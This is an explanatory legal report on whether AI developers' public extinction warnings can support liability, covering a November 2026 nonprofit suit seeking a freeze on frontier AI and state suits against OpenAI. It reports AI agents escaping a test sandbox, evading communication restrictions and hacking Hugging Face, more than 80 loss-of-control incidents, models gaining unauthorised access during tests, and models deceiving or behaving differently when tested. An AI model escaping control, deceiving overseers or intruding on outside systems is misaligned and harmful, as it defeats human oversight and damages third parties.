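# Legal liability of AI developers for existential danger, and the use of their own warnings as evidence

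## What AI developers have said about existential danger, and the basic legal terms

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Since the mid-2010s, several of their leaders have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss, such as losing control of AI for good. Existential danger means a risk of this kind, while catastrophic harm means mass death or very large damage short of extinction.

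Lawyers, state officials, legislators and campaigners now argue that these statements should help make the companies liable, meaning a court could order them to pay or to stop, or punish them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four nonprofits filed against five developers in November 2026, relies heavily on the statements. The strength of this argument depends on who said what, about which systems and in what capacity, and on the meaning of a few legal terms.

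### The statements, 2014 to 2026

By October 2014 Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, had compared the development of AI to "summoning the demon", a phrase that Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote. The phrase is vivid but not a definite claim. Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, was more specific. In February 2015 he wrote on a personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said in public that AI "will probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", and added that there would be great companies in the meantime. The June remark sounds like a quip, unlike the February post. But a late-2024 article in The Obsolete Newsletter, a publication on AI and capitalism, points out that the post came nearly a year before OpenAI formally existed.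 Altman was therefore not yet speaking for the company he now runs, or about anything it sold.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence, 22-word statement that reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 people signed it, including the heads of three leading laboratories: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that the statement was deliberately brief so that experts who disagreed about the specific risks and remedies could still sign it. That breadth makes it somewhat weaker as evidence, because it gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about,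 and signatories commit to little more than the view that some risk exists and deserves attention.

At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' report of the event, *Amodei on AI* (2025), defines p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but that definition is the reporter's. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interprets his words as also covering threats to societal systems and badly misused AI. A court that admits the 25% figure will first have to decide which outcomes it covers.

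In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long technical paper on how the company plans to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely. As an illustration, they describe a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that developers will have such powerful systems by 2030. They define "severe harm" as an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, and give existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples. A few lines later, they write that AGI "could pose potential risk of severe harm". The nonprofits' complaint combines these two sentences into a warning of extinction. That is a fair inference, but it is a stronger statement than either sentence, and neither gives a probability.

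Shah and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma," in which work to prevent severe harms has to start before anyone has clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. They thought a developer could still argue that a model from early 2025 was safe because it could not do severe harm even if it tried, but they expected that this argument might soon stop applying.

The subject reached a mass audience after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. (*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) gives that date; Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, dates the announcement a day earlier.) Coxon had spent about three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for some four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and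 that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He said that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while those at Anthropic understood them but raced anyway, on the theory that any rival would be less careful. The post passed 150 million views, according to a count that Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, attributes to Bloomberg. Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, which bears on the later dispute over whether such warnings are sincere.

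Resignations of this kind had happened before, but the agreement of serving colleagues was new. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, wrote that developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and that concern generally rises with seniority.

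Two qualifications received less attention than the probability figure. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger called the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence arising once AI systems help to build more capable successors. Marks said that he was posting in a personal capacity. Anthropic's spokesperson spoke of "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and pointed to the company's safeguards and its testing for dangerous capabilities. City AM quotes no probability from the spokesperson.

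Seven weeks later, on 26 October 2026, Anthropic itself filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI among the risks to its business, and acknowledges that this concern exists "within our organization". The company also says that insurers might lack the capacity to cover an AI catastrophe. The risk section is unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of 335, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX.

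### Beliefs, findings and disclosures

What a statement can prove in court depends on what kind of statement it is. A personal probability, such as Amodei's or Hubinger's, reports one person's degree of belief, so it is good evidence that the speaker took the danger seriously but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Hubinger gave his own estimate rather than a company forecast, and that subjective probabilities about unprecedented events are not measurements. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people inside a laboratory can use a figure of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A poll of many people is still only evidence of what they believe, though it does show that the belief is not eccentric. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers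 by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe.

Developers have published research findings, which other people can check, about behaviour that someone observed. In June 2025, for instance, Anthropic released a study in which chatbots in fictional test scenarios evaded safeguards, resorted to deception and tried to steal corporate secrets. It takes further argument to conclude from such behaviour that AI may destroy humanity. The DeepMind paper, published under the company's name, supplies some of that argument, but it describes itself as a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution". Citing it as a finding that AI may destroy humanity would overstate what it claims.

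A formal disclosure to investors or regulators has a different source of weight. The company itself is speaking, and it speaks under a legal duty. It would have trouble disowning its own prospectus, as it might disown an employee's post. But US securities law also lets investors sue over important facts that a prospectus leaves out, so the lawyers who draft one have every reason to list whatever might conceivably go wrong. A risk factor therefore commits the company to little beyond "could". Some passages are firmer than that. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that the same filing discloses that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' real systems during cybersecurity tests. That is a report of an event. (Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.)

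This record is awkward to use against a company because the alarming numbers come from individuals, while the corporate documents are cautious. Amodei's 25% is the hardest to classify as personal or corporate. He is a chief executive who was speaking publicly about his company's field, so it would be odd to treat the figure as purely private opinion. However, he described the outcome in vaguer terms than extinction.

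### Leaders who have denied the danger or played it down

Some leaders have given plaintiffs very little to quote. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In April 2024 he was more careful, saying that nothing he expected the field to work on in the next year came close to posing existential risks. More recently he has listed "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence" among his concerns. The nonprofits quote that line against Meta, though it is much milder than anything from Altman or Amodei.

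The Obsolete Newsletter collects similar remarks from other technology executives. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was "overhyped". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, although Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed the extinction statement. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Sundar Pichai of Google said he was optimistic about p(doom) but described the underlying risk as "actually pretty high".

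Altman's public position has changed over time. In November 2023, six months after signing the extinction statement, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." By early September 2026, according to Axios' summary, he and other OpenAI leaders were warning that AI was speeding into a frightening, uncontrollable phase. Lawyers for either side could use these statements to give a plausible account of his views. The date of each statement will matter because most forms of liability depend on what a defendant knew or should have known when it acted.

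### The basic legal terms

In a civil case, a person, company or public body sues, usually for money or a court order, and generally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the government prosecutes, has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for a fine or prison. State attorneys general can bring both kinds of case, so a case brought by a government lawyer may still be civil.

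The usual civil remedy is damages, which is money to compensate for harm already done. A court can also grant an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, before anyone suffers harm. In that case, the judge will normally want to see that the harm is likely and that money could not put it right afterwards. Existential danger meets the second condition, since nobody would be left to pay or receive damages after an extinction, so the dispute will be over whether the harm is likely.

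Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff has to prove four elements. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies.

- **Duty:** the developer owed people like the patient reasonable care.
- **Breach:** it fell short of that care, for example by releasing the model without safeguards that a sensible developer would have used.
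- **Causation:** the death would not have happened without the failure, and was close enough to the sort of harm that made the conduct careless.
- **Damage:** someone suffered an actual injury, here the patient's death.

Foreseeability means whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected this kind of harm. It is relevant to the first three elements, so a warning can help a plaintiff prove them. The test is objective, so a company cannot avoid it merely by staying silent, and its competitors' warnings may count as evidence of what it ought to have expected. But a warning cannot supply the fourth element, actual harm, and courts do not ordinarily award damages for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

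Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and apply a modified form of it to defective products. A developer's admission that it has no reliable way to control a future system could matter here, because it suggests a danger that care alone will not remove. The plaintiff would still have to show harm.

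A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and both prosecutors and civil plaintiffs use the concept. A developer's stated beliefs bear more directly on recklessness than on negligence, because conscious disregard depends on what the defendant actually knew. Someone who has publicly put the chance of disaster at one in four will struggle to plead ignorance, so the argument then turns to whether the risk was unjustifiable. Marks explains that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. A prosecutor might use that explanation as an admission, or a developer might use it as the start of a defence. Some criminal offences punish endangering people even if no one is injured.

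Most of these rules were made for harm that has already happened to someone, and they assume that courts still exist afterwards. If an AI system causes a smaller injury first, a plaintiff can bring an ordinary claim over it and offer the warnings as evidence of what the developer knew. A claim over existential danger itself has no such injury to start from, which raises the question of whether a statement that a product might end the world can create liability when that has not happened.

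## The lawsuit that asks a court to halt frontier AI because of the companies' warnings

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop five frontier AI developers from building systems more capable than those they already had. The nonprofits want an injunction and no damages, so they do not have to prove that human extinction has already occurred or put a monetary value on it. But they must identify a law that the developers are breaking now and persuade a judge to halt the work rather than order the companies to do it more safely.

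### The parties and the order they want

Irreplaceable Education Fund sued with Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was attorney general of New Jersey until January 2026 and then founded a law firm that works on technology accountability, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). Two members of the California bar, Jason Harrow and Tyler Whitmer, are working with him. Harrow is in private practice in Los Angeles. Whitmer works for a nonprofit that focuses mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology, according to its fundraising page, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*.

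The defendants are seven legal entities in five groups: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI's company and foundation, and two SpaceX AI subsidiaries. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposed two-part order. The first part would bar the defendants from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than their best ones on the date of the complaint. The second would bar them from using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. Today's versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could apparently stay on the market, but the companies could not keep improving them.

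States have asked for less. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that eight other states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Both requests would let OpenAI continue if it met a condition, but EconoTimes mentions no such condition in the nonprofits' request.

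### How the complaint uses the warnings

The plaintiffs open their complaint by describing how hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform. In the second paragraph they cite the companies' warnings, writing that "Defendants tell us" the technology poses catastrophic risks and will soon start to improve itself without human help. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write in the third, adding that independent experts agree. The case depends most on the allegation in paragraphs 5 and 6 that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm and know of "no reliable method" to control their systems.

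Paragraphs 7 to 11 then go through the developers one at a time. Besides Altman's two remarks from 2015, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs quote a 2016 magazine profile in which he said that he prepared for survival partly because AI might attack people. They cite Amodei's 25% figure against Anthropic and say that the threat includes a large biological attack, but their source for that scenario is a news report from July 2023, more than two years before he gave the figure. They also quote the warning about insurers from an amended prospectus that Anthropic filed two days before the suit. They add Musk's 2023 phrase "civilization destruction" to his earlier one about the demon in the paragraph on SpaceX. The paragraphs on Google and Meta are the weakest of the five, and rest on the DeepMind paper and on Zuckerberg's remark about keeping control of superintelligence.

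The plaintiffs' summary goes further than these quotations. In paragraph 2, they write that the defendants assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. The five paragraphs on individual companies include only one probability, Amodei's 25%, and he was not speaking specifically about extinction. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for the death of all humans fits the description better, but it was one employee's view.

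The warnings help the plaintiffs by showing that the companies knew of the danger and by making it awkward for them to deny that the danger exists. The second advantage is unusual. In most cases about a hazardous product, the two sides spend years disputing whether it is hazardous, but here the plaintiffs can start by quoting the defendants' own chief executives.

### How the Unfair Competition Law works

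The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The statute applies to any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, whether or not it harms competitors, and a court can issue an injunction against anyone who engages in such a practice or "proposes to engage" in one. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under it. Since 2004 they have also had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which explains why the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with AI risks.

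The "unlawful" limb lets plaintiffs sue under the UCL over violations of other laws. If a restaurant breaks a food-safety code, for example, a plaintiff who lost money as a result can sue under the UCL, even if the code itself gives customers no right to sue. The California Supreme Court described the limb this way in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), its leading decision on the statute. The limb is useful to the nonprofits because most laws that an AI system might break allow only public officials or the direct victim to sue.

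The "unfair" limb can apply to conduct that no statute forbids. The court held in *Cel-Tech* that a practice does not become lawful merely because the legislature has not banned it, so the developers cannot win simply by pointing out that no statute prohibits building superintelligence. California's courts have not settled on one test for unfairness outside disputes between competitors. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. Others require the plaintiff to tie the claim to a public policy that the legislature has already declared, and the *Cel-Tech* court warned judges against enforcing their own notions of fairness.

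The "fraudulent" prong fits the nonprofits' case badly because they say the companies told the truth. California makes nearly the opposite claim in a separate suit under the same statute. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, partly through assurances that it kept strict control over its tests.

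The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI;
- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

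Hacking is the easiest of these to connect to an existing law. Section 502 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer, or cause one to be accessed, without permission, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access without authorisation. Both statutes depend on a state of mind, and the law does not treat an AI agent as a person whose knowledge could count, so the plaintiffs would have to show what the company knew. A developer's warning that its models can break into other systems is good evidence that it knew of the possibility, but much weaker evidence that it knew of a particular break-in. OpenAI did not discover the July attack until days afterwards.

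No statute forbids recursive self-improvement or the development of AGI, so the plaintiffs need either public nuisance or the "unfair" limb to challenge them. They could cite SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, as a declared public policy, since it lists a model's escape from its developer's control among the catastrophic risks it covers. The developers could answer that legislators considered these risks and chose to require published safety plans and reports of serious incidents, without ordering anyone to stop.

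### Public nuisance as a theory against AI development

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. California's Civil Code applies the term to anything that is "injurious to health" or obstructs "the free use of property", if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Broadband Breakfast reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems, and they rely on both past incidents and possible future harm.

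A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury from it. The nonprofits hope to rely on their lost resources instead, by borrowing nuisance law through the UCL. Public officials do not need a special injury, and the California Attorney General pleaded nuisance directly alongside the UCL. *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, in Scientific American, describes another plaintiff's federal suit, which claims nuisance over the deployment of OpenAI's systems, as well as defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The nonprofits are using nuisance law to seek a much larger order than the plaintiffs in these other suits against AI developers.

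A judge decides whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the activity. The defendant's knowledge can also matter a great deal. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies over lead paint because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. That decision is probably the plaintiffs' best precedent, since executives who call their own technology a possible cause of extinction can hardly claim ignorance. However, the paint was already on the walls and harming children, and the court ordered the companies to pay for removing it. The court did not have to decide whether they could develop a new product.

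Courts elsewhere have been less receptive. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law does not extend to making and selling a lawful product. The judges worried that a broader rule would let almost any plaintiff turn a product complaint into a nuisance claim. A California judge does not have to follow them, but the worry applies at least as strongly to a claim about products not yet built.

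The developers can also argue that a model on their own servers interferes with nobody. That would be a good answer if harm began only when a company released its product. But the July incident happened during internal testing, so the plaintiffs have a real example of development, rather than deployment, harming an outsider.

### The argument that the companies have conceded the point

At its strongest, the plaintiffs' case needs very little law. The people who know most about these systems say that they do not fully understand them and that the systems might kill everyone. Current systems have already escaped and attacked other people's computers, yet the companies plan to make them more capable. The plaintiffs argue that nobody who accepts all of this could call it a reasonable way to run a business, and that the companies have accepted it in public.

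The argument holds even if the risk estimates are much too high, because the possible loss is so large. If a judge thought that a 10% chance of extinction was exaggerated a hundredfold, the remaining 0.1% chance would still mean an expected loss of 8 million lives, given a world population of about 8 billion. Any test that weighs harm against usefulness would then require an enormous benefit to justify the risk. Most of the benefits would also go to the companies and their customers, while the risk falls on people who never agreed to it.

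Developers usually reply that if they stopped, less careful rivals would carry on. The plaintiffs dismiss this as an excuse that "no other industry" gets to use. They have also partly answered it by suing five leading American developers at once, since an order against all five would leave none of them at a disadvantage to the other four. The order would not bind companies in China or American companies outside the case. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit whose plaintiffs accuse four of the same developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. A developer that wants everyone to slow down could therefore be sued for arranging it privately, and a court order would remove much of that risk.

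The weakness is the word "conceded", because a company that admits a danger has not admitted that taking the risk is unreasonable. That judgement also depends on the benefits and the alternatives. When Amodei gave the 25% figure, he also put the chance of a very good outcome at 75%. Surgeons routinely tell patients that an operation could kill them, and nobody treats the warning as an admission of malpractice. The comparison is too favourable to the developers, since a patient consents to the risk and the public has not. But it does show that the warnings are not enough, and that the plaintiffs also need to prove that the companies lack adequate control.

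### From incomplete understanding to inadequate control

EconoTimes quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that executives acknowledge they "cannot reliably control" the technology. The actual admissions are narrower. The plaintiffs cite acknowledgements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that they do not understand much of what happens inside their models. Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The first admission is about present models and the second is about a system that does not exist, but the plaintiffs need a claim about the models in between, which the companies would build next year if the court let them.

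Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, objects that the plaintiffs tend to treat incomplete understanding as an inability to exercise meaningful control. People cannot predict an aircraft's behaviour or a medicine's effects with complete certainty, but society permits both because people can assess, limit and monitor the risks. Hetzscholdt argues that a court should therefore ask whether the available controls are adequate for the probability and severity of the harm.

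That objection is logically correct. Doctors used general anaesthetics safely for generations without knowing exactly how they worked. But such examples give developers limited support, because regulators make drug companies and aircraft manufacturers prove that their products are acceptably safe before selling them. Unlike an anaesthetic, an AI model can also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and new versions can gain new abilities. Good test results for one model may therefore be weak evidence about its successor. Hetzscholdt's standard is also demanding when the possible harm is extinction, since controls that are adequate for a faulty chatbot may be far from adequate for a system that could kill everyone.

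The incidents are better evidence about control. Ordinary safeguards, such as keeping an agent in a sealed environment, restricting its communications and monitoring its actions, don't depend on understanding the model's internals. In July, according to Hetzscholdt, OpenAI's agents communicated despite restrictions designed to prevent it, exploited vulnerabilities and reached the internet. The plaintiffs could therefore drop the argument about understanding and argue that the ordinary safeguards failed.

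A failure of control does not prove that control was impossible. The California Attorney General calls the same attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and mocks talk of rogue AI as science fiction. If the Attorney General is right, OpenAI could have prevented the attack with better engineering and closer monitoring, and a court could order it to take those steps. The state's account therefore supports a halt less than the nonprofits' account does, even though it makes OpenAI look more careless.

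After Florida asked for outside oversight of OpenAI's new models, the company said that it had paused training its most capable ones and would not resume until they had additional safeguards, Claims Journal reports. The plaintiffs can cite the pause as proof that stopping is practicable and that the existing safeguards were inadequate, while OpenAI can cite it as proof that it stops when it should. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a White House accord in September that asks developers to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes notes that it has no mandatory timeline or penalties. Because the accord is voluntary, it would probably do little to reassure a judge who doubted the companies' judgement.

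The evidence so far supports the claim that developers have sometimes failed to control their existing systems, and it gives some reason to fear that they will do worse with stronger ones. But it does not establish that no safeguards could make the next model acceptably safe, which is roughly the assumption behind an unconditional halt.

### What "more capable" would mean in an order

If the plaintiffs won, the judge would have to define "more capable" clearly enough for a company to obey the order. Courts punish people who disobey injunctions, so an injunction has to make reasonably clear what it forbids. Capability is hard to define this way because it is not a single quantity. A new model might be better than its predecessor at writing software but worse at biology. A company can also make an old model more useful without retraining it, by giving it better tools or more time on each problem,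 and it is unclear whether that would count as developing a more capable system.

Each of the obvious measures has a flaw. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, give scores that can be compared across models. But a developer can train a model to do well or badly on a particular test, and scores stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The amount of computation used in training is much easier to check, and a company knows it beforehand, but better methods can produce a stronger model from the same computation. A court could instead test for specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into secure networks or helping to design a biological weapon. That would match the plaintiffs' reasons for suing more closely, but it would allow much of the progress they want to stop.

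Timing is also a problem, because a developer usually learns what a model can do by training and then testing it, and by then the developer may already have breached a ban on development. The order would probably have to limit something the company can measure in advance, which again means computation, with its drawbacks.

The baseline for the limit is also uncertain. Developers often have stronger models in the laboratory than on sale, so a judge would need confidential evidence of what each company had on 12 November. The judge would also have to decide whether the limit applied to each company's own best system, which would keep a developer that was behind on that date behind, or to the best system in the whole group, which would let the weaker companies keep building until they caught up. A court-appointed independent expert might settle the measurements but not that choice.

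The second part of the order is easier to state, but its scope depends on what "autonomously" means. An AI system that chooses experiments, runs them and uses the results to train its successor would clearly fall within the ban. It is less clear whether the ban would apply if an engineer glanced at each step for a few seconds before approving it. A court could require meaningful human review, but would then have to decide how much review is meaningful. That seems easier than measuring capability, because a judge can examine who made which decisions.

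The requested freeze is also poorly matched to the harm that has already occurred. The systems that hacked other computers in July existed before the complaint, and a freeze at the level of 12 November would leave them in use. An order requiring secure testing, outside monitoring and prompt reporting would address that harm more directly. A freeze makes sense mainly as protection against the larger danger the executives warned about, for which the plaintiffs' evidence is least direct. Hetzscholdt similarly finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for this particular injunction "considerably more difficult". Before the nonprofits sued, lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could obtain a court order to prevent an AI disaster.

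### The state of the case

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no court response from any defendant. California gives a defendant 30 days to respond after formally receiving a complaint. The thirtieth day after this suit was filed is a Saturday, so even a company that received the complaint on the day of filing has until Monday 14 December.

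Defendants in the companies' position usually start with a demurrer, a request to dismiss the case because the allegations, even if true, do not amount to a legal claim. To rule on it, the judge would assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, including the allegation that there is no reliable means of control. The companies would not yet have to say whether their leaders meant their warnings about extinction.

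## State lawsuits that combine the warnings with actual incidents

At least ten American states have sued OpenAI since June 2026. A state can argue that the company knew of a particular danger, tested or released its system anyway, and so caused a real incident. If that is right, the company broke the law whether the chance of AI ending the world is 25% or zero. The warnings help the state only by showing that the company should have expected the incident.

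The argument works best when the warning and the incident are of the same kind. Suppose a chemical company tells investors that an old tank may leak, leaves the tank alone, and then the tank leaks. A court can hold the company liable without deciding how bad the worst possible leak would have been. The chief executive's opinion that chemistry could one day destroy civilisation would be of little use to the court. California's case is close to this pattern because it concerns the kind of cyberattack that OpenAI had long warned about. The other states mostly complain about chatbots and children, and warnings of extinction are much less relevant to those complaints.

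### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no uncontrolled contact with the outside world. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or break into another company's servers. Hundreds of agents running on these models reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. California says the attack lasted about two and a half days.

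Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July.

The incident is unusually favorable to a plaintiff. When someone uses a chatbot to plan a crime, the developer can blame the user, but these models were unreleased, so OpenAI had no customer to blame. The victim, Hugging Face, was an outside company that had not agreed to take part. But no one told the agents to attack it, so a plaintiff has to rely on what OpenAI knew and how carelessly it ran the tests.

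State officials responded within weeks. According to the Iowa Attorney General, a coalition of them asserted in August that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe put their states at imminent risk of substantial harm. Alabama then issued a subpoena, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) refers to a "complete lack of oversight". OpenAI had by then said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

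### California's suit of 16 November

California sued OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company in the San Francisco Superior Court, four days after the nonprofits filed their case there. The state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state seeks an order against the unfair practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Boone reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

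California argues that the attack was foreseeable. It says OpenAI knew that its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and attack them without human help, and that they behaved unpredictably and could resort to deception or destruction to finish a task. OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but, according to the California Attorney General, deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. That left the sandbox and the people monitoring it as the main protection, and the state alleges that both were inadequate. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

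The allegation about earlier signs matters most, because evidence that a company's own agents have already escaped is a reason to stop the test, while a general warning that AI can hack is a reason to be careful. Removing safeguards is easier to defend, since a developer cannot measure what a model can do if the model keeps refusing to try, but it makes the quality of the sandbox more important. The phrase "ignored or missed" also leaves open how much OpenAI knew. The state has a case for something close to recklessness if staff saw the signs and carried on, and a case about poor monitoring if they never noticed.

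California says OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring customers and the public that it monitored its models and tested them securely. The state uses the warnings to show what OpenAI knew, and the assurances to show that it misled people. OpenAI could reply that its warnings had told everyone about the danger, but this would only partly answer the claim. The alleged deception was about how strong the controls were, and people who knew about the danger could still have been misled about the precautions.

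California quotes one warning of catastrophe, in which current and former OpenAI employees describe a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The state cites it to explain why the matter is urgent, but neither of its claims depends on the warning, so California could win on both even if the judge thought the employees were badly mistaken.

### The allegation of 80 incidents

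Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI itself told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Such an admission to a law-enforcement office is better evidence about a developer's control over its agents than an executive's guess at a conference.

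But the figure doesn't show how serious the incidents were. Some were plainly serious. California describes attacks on databases of widely used code and on foreign government databases holding health information, and an incident in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Others may have been trivial, but the state complains that OpenAI has refused to supply details of the full set, so nobody outside the company can yet say what a typical incident looked like.

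OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further cases. These steps are a better defence against the charge of secrecy than against the charge of carelessness, because they all came after the attack. The point about other laboratories could help OpenAI by suggesting that it was no worse than its competitors. It could also help the other side, because if the whole industry recognised the problem before July, a careful company would have planned for it.

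### Florida's suit of June 2026

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack, so its original case is about ChatGPT. The suit is separate from the state's criminal investigation of the company. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) mainly accuses OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers, while knowing that it could give dangerous advice. Four of its ten counts rest on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the rough equivalent of California's Unfair Competition Law. The others are negligence, gross negligence, two forms of strict product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

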